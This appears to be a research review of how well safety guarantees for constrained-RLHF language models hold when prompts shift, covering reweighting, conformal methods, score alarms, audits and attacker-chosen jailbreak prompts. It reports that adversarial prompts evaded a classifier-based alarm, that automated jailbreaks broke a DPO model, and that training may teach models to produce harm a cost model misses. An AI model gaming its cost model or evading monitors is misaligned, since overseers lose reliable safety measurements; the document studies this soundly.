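1. A classifier that separates the two sets of prompts gives an interval for each weight. If the two densities are smooth enough, all the intervals contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ_w. The method uses the midpoint, ŵ(x).
2. The method keeps each scored example with probability ŵ(x)/b, where b is at least as large as every ŵ. About n/b examples remain, and they resemble a sample from Q.
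3. For every loss level t, the method computes a lower bound on the share of responses with a loss of at most t. These bounds all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. To allow for errors in the weights, the method subtracts ε/(1 − ε) from each share, where ε is the width of the widest interval and has to be below 1. The result holds for Q with probability at least 1 − δ_w − δ.

The formula for the last step should take the larger of the corrected share and zero. As printed, it takes the smaller, which would never give a useful bound.

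In the drug-dose example, b is 50, so only about 80 of the 4,000 examples remain. If none of those 80 responses is harmful, the exact 90% upper bound on the harm rate is about 2.8%, compared with 0.058% for all 4,000 under P. The correction for uncertain weights then adds ε/(1 − ε), which is 5.3 percentage points even when ε is only 0.05. To certify a harm rate below 0.1%, the developer would need an interval narrower than about 0.001 for every weight, which is unrealistic when some weights are as large as 50.

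Zollo and colleagues tested the procedure with 40,000 scored examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 38,961 unscored prompts from its red-team data. They calculated an upper bound, with 90% confidence, on the median toxicity of the chatbot's responses to the red-team prompts. A bound that ignored the shift was 0.00078, slightly below the measured median of 0.00083, so it failed. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which held but was about 19 times the measured value.

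This method can bound the median more easily than the upper tail of the losses, where rare harms are. If the correction is 5 percentage points, a bound on the median comes from roughly the 55th percentile of the resampled losses. A bound on the 99th percentile would have to come from the 104th, which doesn't exist, so the method could only return the maximum loss.

The unscored prompts must also be a random sample from Q. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge this and see no obvious way to give a useful bound for an arbitrary shift without data from the new distribution. A red-team dataset is only a stand-in for the prompts that future attackers will write.

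### Unknown weights and known groups

The later paper *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies selective predictors, which answer when they are confident and otherwise decline. The predictor must answer at least a given share of prompts from Q and get at most a given share of those answers wrong. Without the first requirement, it could pass by declining almost everything. Liu and colleagues prove that when the weights are unknown, no fixed number of labelled and unlabelled examples is enough to certify that a predictor meets both requirements under every shift with a bounded density ratio. Certification becomes possible if the shift only changes the shares of groups that the developer defined in advance.

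In a synthetic audit of 1,024 settings, Liu and colleagues' procedure issued certificates in 583 with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights, and none of these certificates was false. A plug-in method and weighted conformal prediction, neither of which guarantees both limits, broke them by a statistically significant margin in 662 and 40 settings, respectively. When Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from SQuAD to NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, the procedure did not issue a certificate.

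*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere and colleagues, 2022) also addresses shifts in group shares. It extends Seldonian algorithms, the family that includes HC-RLHF, with algorithms called Shifty. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes the method for cases where the developer knows the groups' shares in deployment, either exactly or within intervals. Like HC-RLHF, Shifty trains a model on one part of the data and tests it on the other, but its upper bound is on unfairness in deployment. Giguere and colleagues tested a version that uses the t-test, with data about university entrance exams and students' later success. Its models avoided unfair bias under demographic shift, while those from existing methods did not.

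The same approach could bound a harm rate. Suppose the upper bounds are 0.1% for ordinary prompts and 5% for hostile ones, and both hold at once. If the developer knows hostile prompts make up 1% to 10% of traffic, the overall rate is at most 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. The developer doesn't have to estimate a weight for every prompt, but does have to assume the mix of prompts within each group stays the same.

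### Adjusting a threshold as prompts arrive

Some methods update a threshold continuously instead of certifying a model once. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, predict an upper limit on the risk score of each response and learn the actual score afterwards. The aim is for a share α of scores to exceed their predicted limit. Let αₜ be the level at step t, and let errₜ be 1 if the score exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. The update is

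αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

After a violation, the level falls, so the next limit is higher. For any sequence of T prompts, the violation rate differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(Tγ). With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the difference is at most 1.9 percentage points.

However, it doesn't limit harm directly. If responses become more harmful, the predicted limit rises until, once again, only about 10% of scores exceed it. The service is safer only if a high limit triggers some action, such as refusing to answer or sending the response for review. The guarantee also holds only on average over time, so several good weeks can offset a bad one.

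Opoku and Banahene expected to improve the predictions by giving more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. This reduces the mismatch between old and new prompts but also lowers the effective sample size. In their tests on question answering and toxic text, weighting did not consistently work better than using a short window of recent prompts.

Continuous adjustment can't make a poor predictor reliable either. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that under gradual shifts over time, adjustment reduced the number of configurations with violations from 15 of 25 to 1. After the system was moved to a different dataset, 14 of 16 runs missed the risk target both with and without adjustment. The few runs that met it declined to answer almost everything.

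### Two ways reweighting fails

Two studies from 2026, one on safety classifiers and one on selective predictors, show reweighting failing in practice. Neither tested a model trained with constrained RLHF.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested four classifiers that score how unsafe a prompt is. After a shift, a second classifier estimated density ratios to weight the calibration examples. It used embeddings, the lists of numbers a safety classifier uses to represent text. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 300 calibration examples. For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old and new prompts perfectly, and every calibration example received the minimum permitted weight, 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, so the method had stopped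 adapting without any error message.

The effective sample size did not reveal the problem, because it was 300 out of 300, its best possible value. To test whether a shift was necessary, Leong split unshifted prompts for one of the classifiers into two random groups of unequal size. The second classifier memorised its training examples, telling the groups apart with 94% accuracy on those examples but doing no better than chance on held-out data. Testing the classifier on held-out prompts would therefore reveal the problem. If it still separates P from Q perfectly there, the two may barely overlap, and no weights can help.

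Leong found that reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on a collection of real jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Coverage is the share of examples whose correct label was among those the method included as plausible, and the target was 90%. It rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong did not measure whether the reduction restored coverage on the other types of shift. The test also wasn't a pure covariate shift, because every calibration example was harmless and every new example was harmful.

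Reweighting also fails when the inputs stay the same but the outcomes change. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a selective predictor that identifies what a user wants, with a target precision of 90%. When 30% of requests were outside its scope, precision fell to 75.3%. Exact weights raised precision to 93.5%, but the predictor then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

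Priye and colleagues then turned some of the predictor's confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. The true density ratios therefore all equal 1 and cannot be used to detect the problem. With fresh labels and a 5% shift, the predictor regained 91.3% precision but answered only 51.7% of requests. With a 10% shift, it could not certify any answers. A model update or a new system prompt can have the same effect on a language model.

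### Alarms, audits and retraining

A developer can respond to changing prompts by setting alarms on the distribution of scores, auditing labelled live traffic, or retraining on newly found failures. The alarm figures in the table come from Leong. The audit figures are for 90% confidence and assume the auditors find no harmful responses.

| Response | Harm labels needed | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
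| Alarm on scores | None | About 40 prompts after a complete switch, about 365 if 20% of traffic changes | 2–10% of streams of 500 harmless prompts, 23% on mixed traffic before recalibration |
| Labelled audit | At least 230 for a 1% limit, 2,302 for 0.1% | About 46,000 prompts for a 0.1% limit if 5% of traffic is labelled | A safe model can fail, depending on the number of labels |
| Retraining | Labels for the failures and for a new test | Time to find the failures, train and test | None of its own, since it starts from known failures |

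Leong's alarm compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and sounds when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. In 800 runs, the prompts switched from harmless to mostly harmful after 500 steps. The alarm eventually sounded in every run, but 106 runs did not count as valid detections because it sounded too early or also sounded on an unchanged stream. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. For individual combinations of classifier and shift, the average delay over both window sizes ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 prompts.

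A service that receives 100,000 prompts a day handles 200 streams of 500. At the false-alarm rates Leong measured, it would have roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day. Harmless traffic that mixed creative writing, code and long conversations raised one classifier's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

An alarm shows that the distribution of scores has changed, which can happen while harm falls. If hostile prompts drop from 73% of traffic to 1%, the scores change greatly and the model gives fewer harmful responses. Leong says the experiment tested whether the alarm detected a constructed change in scores, not whether it detected a drop in accuracy. Harm can also rise without an alarm. When the new prompts were 22 attacks designed to make one classifier score them as safe, the alarm on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs.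 An alarm based only on prompts would also miss a model update that made responses more harmful.

An audit measures harm directly by repeating the held-out test on a random sample of live prompts. The smallest possible audit has just enough prompts for the exact binomial bound to meet the limit if no response is harmful. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use this rule for a system that flags errors in medical summaries. With a 15% limit and 95% confidence, they need at least 19 documents. They recalibrate on representative local examples in each new setting. A change in prompt format alone can make recalibration necessary. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the risk limit was 0.10, but a threshold set for one template produced a risk of 0.203 on another that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating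 on examples with the new template reduced the risk to 0.067.

Audits need many more labels when the true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues consider an audit that must show, with 95% confidence, that a predictor's error rate is within a 10% limit. A predictor with a true error rate of 5% meets that limit, but it needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 labels per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 per group if it is 9%.

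Audits can also be slow to detect a small change. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift in outcomes within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. Auditing more often also increases the number of labels each audit needs. If a developer wants 90% confidence across 12 monthly audits together, each has to use δ = 0.1/12, which raises the minimum for a 0.1% limit from 2,302 labels per audit to about 4,785.

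A developer can use alarms to direct the audits, for example by labelling 50% of the prompts in an unusual cluster and 1% of the rest. The results then need reweighting, but the developer knows the exact weights because it set the sampling rates. Large weights still reduce the effective sample size.

Retraining is the only one of the three responses that changes the model's behaviour. Dai and colleagues retrained with their red-team prompts. But adding failures to a constraint on average cost may have little effect. Suppose 5,000 training prompts have an average cost of −3.2, and the developer adds 50 failures with a cost of +10 each. The new average is about −3.07, which still meets a limit of −3, so the added failures would not raise the multiplier. The failures need their own constraint or a larger share of the training prompts. The retrained model then needs a new audit on fresh prompts.

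## What Safe RLHF evaluations show on prompts outside training

In their work on HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from testing finished models on fixed sets of prompts instead of live traffic. When the same judge scores responses to prompts like those in training and to prompts from elsewhere, the difference in scores indicates how much of the improvement carries over.

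The table lists the main evaluations. Its third column is based on where the prompts came from, which is only a rough guide to how much they differ from the training prompts.

| Evaluation | Prompts | Relation to training | Judge | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Purpose-written, open-source and red-team prompts | Partly the same sources | Paid human raters | Size not given |
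| Peng and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF test set | Same source | Cost model used in training | Whole test set |
| Peng and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF test set | Same source | GPT-4o | 100 prompts |
| Peng and colleagues | Four outside datasets | Other sources | GPT-4o | 418 prompts |
| Chittepu and colleagues (RAD) | BeaverTails test set | Same source | Cost model used in training | Three training runs |
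| Chittepu and colleagues (RAD) | HarmBench | Other source | GPT-4o-mini, comparing pairs | Three training runs |
| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | BeaverTails test set | Same source | A separate cost model, and GPT-4o-mini | 1,024 prompts |

### Human ratings of the Beaver models

Dai and colleagues wrote some of their evaluation prompts to cover the 14 harm categories, took others from open-source datasets but kept them out of training, and added 10% of the prompts from each phase of red-teaming. Paid raters marked 53.08% of the responses from Alpaca-7B, the starting model, as harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from Beaver-v3.

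Because people made these judgements, the result is good evidence that Beaver-v3 did more than learn to score well on its cost model. However, many of the test prompts were closely related to the training prompts. Annotators had labelled the training data with the same 14 categories, and the red-team prompts came from the same phases as the red-team prompts used in training. The red-teamers attacked Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, so the set contains no prompts aimed at Beaver-v3's particular weaknesses.

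The 2.45% is also an average over the three kinds of prompt. If red-team prompts made up a tenth of the set, as many as 24.5% of the responses to them could have been harmful. The paper gives the make-up of the set but not its size, which is needed to calculate the statistical uncertainty. With 490 prompts, for example, 12 harmful responses would give 2.45%, with an exact binomial 90% upper bound of about 3.6%.

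The way the team selected and ran the models may have lowered the figure a little. The team chose among versions saved at different training steps by combining human ratings on a small test set with scores from a "unified" reward model and cost model, trained on data from all three rounds. Only versions that did well went on to the full test. If the small set was part of the full one, some of the test prompts had already influenced the choice of model. For its plots of cost scores on this evaluation set, the team generated responses by greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token. If the raters saw these responses, the test missed any harmful ones that appear only with random sampling.

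### A drop from 91% to 51%

Peng and colleagues compared their method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and SACPO. For the Safe RLHF baseline, they used Beaver-v1 for Alpaca-7B and ran Safe RLHF themselves for Llama3.2-3B. SACPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without reinforcement learning, and handles helpfulness and safety in separate steps. In the table, a response counts as safe if the cost model scores it at zero or less, or if GPT-4o scores it above 5 out of 10.

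| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
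| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Beaver-v1 falls from 90.58% to 51.16%, but both the judge and the prompts changed. For the first figure, the cost model scored responses to the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues compiled. For the second, GPT-4o scored responses to 518 prompts, of which 100 came from that test set and 418 came from four datasets that Bianchi and colleagues published. We can't tell from the two percentages alone whether GPT-4o was stricter or the prompts were harder.

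Both judges would have to score responses to both groups of prompts to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompts. Peng and colleagues' per-dataset results cover three of these four combinations for Beaver-v1. The 44% is an average over the four outside datasets, weighted by their size.

| Share of Beaver-v1's responses judged safe | Cost model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | 90.58% | 81% |
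| Four outside datasets | Not measured | 44% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, changing the judge lowers the safe share by about 10 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, changing the prompts lowers it by 37 points, so the prompts account for most of the total drop. Sampling error is too small to explain the 37-point drop, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's safe share is about 72% to 88% on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and about 39% to 49% on the other prompts.

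Peng and colleagues did not run the cost model on the outside prompts because it might be inaccurate on data from a different distribution. Its scores would still be useful. If it rated about 44% of the responses as safe, as GPT-4o did, the two models' ratings would at least match on the overall level of harm. If it rated 85% as safe, one of the models would be wrong about a large share of the responses, and people would have to label a sample to find out which. The scores would also give the average cost on the outside prompts, which is what the constraint limits. Beaver-v1 had a limit of zero, and its average cost on the test set was 12.5 points below that. Whether it meets the limit on the outside prompts is unknown, even though GPT-4o rated more than half of its responses there as unsafe.

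### How much of the improvement carried over

The outside prompts were harder from the start, so the scores after training need to be compared with those before it. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe for models that started from Alpaca-7B. The last row is again weighted by dataset size.

| Dataset | Prompts | Before training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
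| PKU-SafeRLHF test set | 100 | 48.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 15.5% | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Hateful speech | 178 | 19.8% | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |
| Four outside datasets | 418 | 18% | 44% | 57% | 67% |

On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Safe RLHF reduced the unsafe share from 52% to 19%, removing almost two-thirds of the unsafe responses. On the outside prompts, it reduced the unsafe share from 82% to 56%, removing about a third. The results for Llama3.2-3B were similar, with the unsafe share falling from 63% to 27% on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and from about 82% to 60% on the outside prompts. Training therefore helped on prompts from new sources, but it removed only about half as large a proportion of the unsafe responses.

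The gain also varied greatly between datasets. It was 51 points for malicious instructions, which are explicit requests for harmful help written by GPT-3, but only 6 points for physical safety, a difference small enough to be chance. A typical physical-safety prompt asks why holding soda in the mouth for an hour removes plaque. Such a request sounds harmless, but the advice is false and dangerous. A plausible explanation for the gap is that malicious instructions look more like the provocative questions in the training data, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

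Safe RLHF beat SACPO by 12 points on the familiar PKU-SafeRLHF prompts but lost to it by about 13 points on the outside prompts. The hateful-speech prompts accounted for the largest part of that reversal, with a gap of 21 points, about four times its standard error. A developer who chose between these two models using a held-out test from P would have picked the one that was less safe on the outside prompts.

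The absolute figures depend on GPT-4o's scoring instructions, which mix safety with other qualities. GPT-4o had to give higher scores to responses that followed the user's instructions and, once a response was safe, look for more helpful information. A harmless but useless answer might therefore score 5 or less and count as unsafe. This could inflate the 56% unsafe share, which is better treated as GPT-4o's judgment than as a harm rate that people would confirm. But the instructions were the same for every dataset, so they don't by themselves explain why results were so much better on familiar prompts.

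### Win rates on HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues trained both Safe RLHF and their own method, RAD, from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. On the BeaverTails test set, their cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 55% for the starting model. The seven versions of RAD, which put different weights on high costs, ranged from 88% to 97%. The two lowest, 88% and 92%, also varied the most across three training runs, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points.

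GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model trained with Safe RLHF or the starting model gave the less harmful response to each of HarmBench's adversarial prompts. The Safe RLHF model won 68.1% of the comparisons, tied 20.4% and lost 11.5%. The standard deviations over three runs were at most 2.6 points, so the improvement is clear.

RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF is much less certain. The table gives the results of each version against Safe RLHF, with standard deviations over the three runs. The margin is the share of wins minus the share of losses. Its spread can be worked out from the other three, because wins, ties and losses add up to 100% in every run:

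Var(win − loss) = 2 Var(win) + 2 Var(loss) − Var(tie).

| Weighting in RAD | Win | Tie | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0 ± 6.9% | 22.2 ± 15.0% | 39.8 ± 8.4% | −1.8 ± 3.4 |
| One high quantile (VaR) | 39.6 ± 10.6% | 28.6 ± 16.8% | 31.8 ± 9.7% | +7.8 ± 11.4 |
| CVaR | 28.6 ± 7.8% | 46.5 ± 2.1% | 24.9 ± 6.6% | +3.7 ± 14.3 |
| Linear | 34.2 ± 2.8% | 37.0 ± 12.8% | 28.9 ± 13.4% | +5.3 ± 14.5 |
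| Wang | 24.7 ± 1.7% | 49.7 ± 7.4% | 25.5 ± 8.1% | −0.8 ± 9.1 |
| Exponential | 28.0 ± 6.1% | 52.2 ± 7.0% | 19.9 ± 2.2% | +8.1 ± 5.9 |
| Power | 30.4 ± 2.0% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 20.7 ± 2.7% | +9.7 ± 4.6 |

With three runs, a margin must be about 2.5 standard deviations to be significant in a t-test at the 5% level. The power version comes closest, at 2.1, so no single margin is significant. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that giving extra weight to high costs makes a model more robust to a change of prompts. Five of the seven margins are positive, and the uniform version has the lowest, which fits that idea. But the seven versions share a starting model, a cost model and an opponent, so they are not seven independent tests of it.

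Even a precise win rate can't show that a model meets a limit on harm. Safe RLHF's record against the starting model could occur with very different harm rates. If every win is a safe response against a harmful one, every loss is the reverse, and both responses are safe in every tie, Safe RLHF's harm rate would be 11.5%. The record could be the same with a harm rate of 100%, if every response from both models is harmful and the judge chooses the one with less dangerous detail. The harm rate could also be zero, if the responses that lost were safe but worded slightly less carefully.

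Elo scores, which summarise many pairwise comparisons in one number per model, have the same limitation. Human raters gave Beaver-v3 a harmlessness score 238 points above Alpaca-7B's. Under the usual Elo formula, they would judge Beaver-v3's response less harmful about 80% of the time. That difference doesn't determine the models' harm rates, which were 2.45% for Beaver-v3 and 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues know these rates only because they also asked the raters whether each response was safe.

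Recent evaluations still mix win rates with absolute scores. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) includes a reimplementation of Safe RLHF-V among its baselines and covers six safety benchmarks for models that handle images and text. It avoids some of the weaknesses above by averaging the scores of two AI judges and running every benchmark three times. It reports win rates against the base model for two of the benchmarks, including BeaverTails, and absolute scores for the other four. Only the absolute scores could be compared with a safety limit. Other recent work on constrained methods, such as the fine-tuning experiments of Entesari and Fazlyab, reports absolute harm rates.

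### The cost model as a measuring instrument

When a cost model judges the finished model, its own errors become part of the result. Suppose that a share u of responses is really unsafe, and that the cost model catches a share a of these and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. The unsafe share it reports is then

a · u + f · (1 − u).

Both a and f can change with the prompts and the model that writes the responses. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy only on their own annotated data, where the unified cost model classified 85.83% of responses correctly. If it misclassified safe and unsafe responses at the same rate, it would flag about 14% of a perfectly safe model's responses as unsafe.

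Whether the third cost model's 85.88% accuracy is impressive depends on how many of the test responses were unsafe. Only about 11% of the responses that annotators labelled for the third round were unsafe, because the model had become safer. If the test data had the same mix, labelling every response safe would have been correct 89% of the time, slightly more often than the cost model. If the test data were balanced, as they were for the unified model, 85.88% would be much better than guessing.

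Figures from Peng and colleagues allow a rough check of the first-round cost model after training. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the cost model and GPT-4o flagged similar shares of Alpaca-7B's responses as unsafe (56% and 52%). After Safe RLHF, the cost model flagged 9.4% and GPT-4o flagged 19%. If GPT-4o was right, the cost model flagged at most half of Beaver-v1's unsafe responses (9.4/19), even on familiar prompts. If it also flagged half of the unsafe responses to the outside prompts and no safe ones, the empty cell in the two-by-two table would be 72% safe, compared with GPT-4o's 44%.

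One explanation for the gap is that training taught the model to write unsafe responses that the cost model misses. Dai and colleagues knew of this risk and chose model versions partly to avoid it. The evidence here is mixed. RePO, which trained against the same cost model, has a gap of only 2 points on Alpaca-7B, while SACPO, which did not train against it, has a gap of 12 points. With 100 prompts, each of GPT-4o's figures also has a standard error of 2 to 5 points.

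The 93% safety rate that Chittepu and colleagues report for Safe RLHF may have the same problem as the thresholds in HC-RLHF. They say they trained their cost model with the standard preference objective, but also that they followed the Safe RLHF procedure, which adds safety labels. If they left out the labels, the zero point of the cost scale is arbitrary, and a different zero point could make the same responses 80% or 99% safe. Comparisons between models on the same scale would still be meaningful.

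*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises even the original cost model. According to the paper, it reacts to sensitive keywords more than to meaning, so it flags safe responses that contain such words and misses harmful ones that don't. It can also give a safe response a positive cost just because another safe response was slightly less harmful. The training objective does not ask for this second error. Take two safe responses, and let the less harmful one have a fixed cost of b. The terms that involve the other response's cost, a′, are

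−log σ(a′ − b) − log σ(−a′),

and their sum is smallest at a′ = b/2. If b is −6, the best value for the slightly more harmful response is −3, which is still on the safe side. A positive score for a safe response is therefore a failure to fit the data, which becomes more likely on unfamiliar text, or a sign that the labels were missing.

The keyword problem is more worrying for new prompts. Dangerous advice about brushing teeth or mixing cleaning products may contain no word the cost model has learned to associate with harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes training on absolute safety labels instead, and reports that the resulting model is about eight times as efficient at identifying unsafe responses. That comparison uses the paper's own benchmark, so it is weaker evidence than a test on data neither group chose.

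*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows how results can differ when only the judge changes. The paper's method leaves the language model unchanged. In one version, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the method returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. The paper reports results on the same 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts from two judges: Safe RLHF's unified reward and cost models, and GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Both ranked Safe RLHF as the best overall compromise between the two qualities. But according to the cost model, responses were highly harmful at λ = 0 and became much safer as λ rose, while λ made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

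The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified models, so both ratings seem to reflect overall quality. The paper therefore recommends the unified models for checking whether a constraint holds. Another possible explanation is that the cost model that selected the responses and the one that judged them may share blind spots, because they were trained on closely related annotations. Responses selected to score well on one would then also score well on the other, whether or not they were safer. Human labels for a few hundred of the responses could distinguish between the two explanations.

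### Whether constrained training instils a rule

Some researchers expect constrained training to generalise better than these results suggest. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, write that Safe RLHF produces "a policy that internalizes constraints against unsafe behavior". They argue that its safeguards are harder to get around outside the training distribution than those of ordinary RLHF, because a model trained to avoid forbidden content altogether has less for users to exploit. They make this claim in a review of earlier work, and one of the main sources they cite for it is a 2019 benchmark for safe exploration, which predates the method's use on language models.

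The evidence fits a weak form of the claim, that safety training makes a model safer on new prompts. Beaver-v1 was safer than Alpaca-7B on all four outside datasets, and Safe RLHF clearly beat its starting model on HarmBench. Neither result would be likely if the models had only memorised which training prompts to refuse. But Beaver-v1 is a counterexample to the stronger claim that a model which reliably follows a rule on familiar prompts also does so on others. The share of its responses that GPT-4o judged safe fell from 81% to 44%, and it hardly improved on physical safety.

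Dai and colleagues found similar examples through red-teaming. When they asked directly whether restricting access to education is beneficial, the answer was no, but Beaver-v2 sometimes listed advantages when told to explain them. Beaver-v3 refused that second request after a further round of training that included red-team prompts. This looks more like learning from examples of each kind of request than applying a general rule.

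Chua and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which an agent moves through a grid of 25 rooms, described in text, and has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. The agent learns the constraint from examples of safe and unsafe routes. After 100 epochs of training, the researchers added a second danger zone, and the average number of violations per attempt rose from 0.83 to 1.52. It rose from 1.76 to 2.59 for an agent with no constraint, and from 1.10 to 1.86 for one with a hand-written constraint. The learned constraint still helped after the change, but the reduction in violations compared with no constraint fell from 53% to 41%. Training continued after the change, with new examples that included the second danger zone, so the experiment measures how well an agent adapts with further training. A deployed model has to handle new prompts without that training.

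A second version used DistilBERT, a small language model, and had no violations before or after the change. Its average success rate over ten trials was 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, the agent must have always reached the goal in two trials and never in the other eight. An agent that rarely reaches the goal can avoid danger without having learned a rule, much as a language model can by refusing every request. With the hand-written constraint, the same model reached the goal 90% of the time and averaged fewer than 0.1 violations.

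Safe RLHF has not been compared with ordinary RLHF on unfamiliar prompts. Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary RLHF model on responses from their first round and found that it improved much less in harmlessness than Safe RLHF, but they compared the two on their own evaluation set. The tests on outside prompts by Peng and colleagues and in the RAD experiments did not include an ordinary RLHF model. Researchers could test directly whether constrained training instils a rule by training one model with the constraint and one without it on the same prompts, then having the same judge score both on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. If it does, the constrained model should lose less of its safety when the prompts change.

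## Prompts chosen by an attacker

Attackers choose prompts because the model fails on them. Ordinary users may also send prompts that the developer did not expect, but not for that reason. Once the developer has finished the model, an attacker searches for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safety training. Q then depends on the model, so fixing one weakness changes which prompts attackers send next.

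### The worst reachable prompt

Let R be the set of prompts that an attacker can reach, given the service's length limits and filters and the attacker's own time and skill. As before, h(x) is the chance of a harmful response to prompt x. The relevant quantity is now a maximum instead of an average:

h_max = the largest value of h(x) for any x in R.

This maximum can be 100% even when the harm rate under P is close to zero. An average limits the harm rate of a single prompt even less than that of a small group of users. In Safe RLHF's first round, each of the 5,318 prompts made up about 0.02% of the set, so the model could fail every time on any one of them and still have an average harm rate below 0.1%. A prompt that P never produces doesn't affect H(P) at all. CVaR doesn't solve the problem, because it still averages over a fraction of P, and an attacker needs only one prompt.

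Testing gives no upper limit on h_max either. The highest failure rate a developer finds is a lower bound, since an attacker may find a prompt with a higher rate.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) tested a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model gave no harmful response to 100 direct requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The 90% upper bound on its harm rate for such requests would be 2.3% by the exact binomial method. The most effective of the automated attacks that reworked the same requests succeeded on 61% of them. The 2.3% bound is still correct for direct requests, but it doesn't apply to prompts optimised against the model.

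### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.058% | 5.6% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

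The middle row uses the 90% upper bound from a test in which 4,000 prompts produced no harmful responses. With that result, the developer still can't rule out a 44% chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 attempts. To lower that figure to 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 230,000 test responses, all harmless.

Real attempts are not independent, and they do not all have the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates two cases. If each attempt targets a newly chosen harmful request, only the average success rate matters and the formula holds. If the attacker keeps trying one request, the result also depends on how success rates vary between requests. Suppose the average is 0.1%. If every request has that rate, 1,000 attempts at one request have a 63% chance of at least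 one success. If one request in 1,000 always works and the others never do, that chance is only 0.1%. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can raise it back to 63% by choosing a new request for each attempt.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that, for each prompt, the chance of every attempt failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over prompts can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because some prompts are very hard to break. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that no fixed power law describes the average. It also warns that leaving out the prompts that an attack never broke makes a model look weaker than it is.

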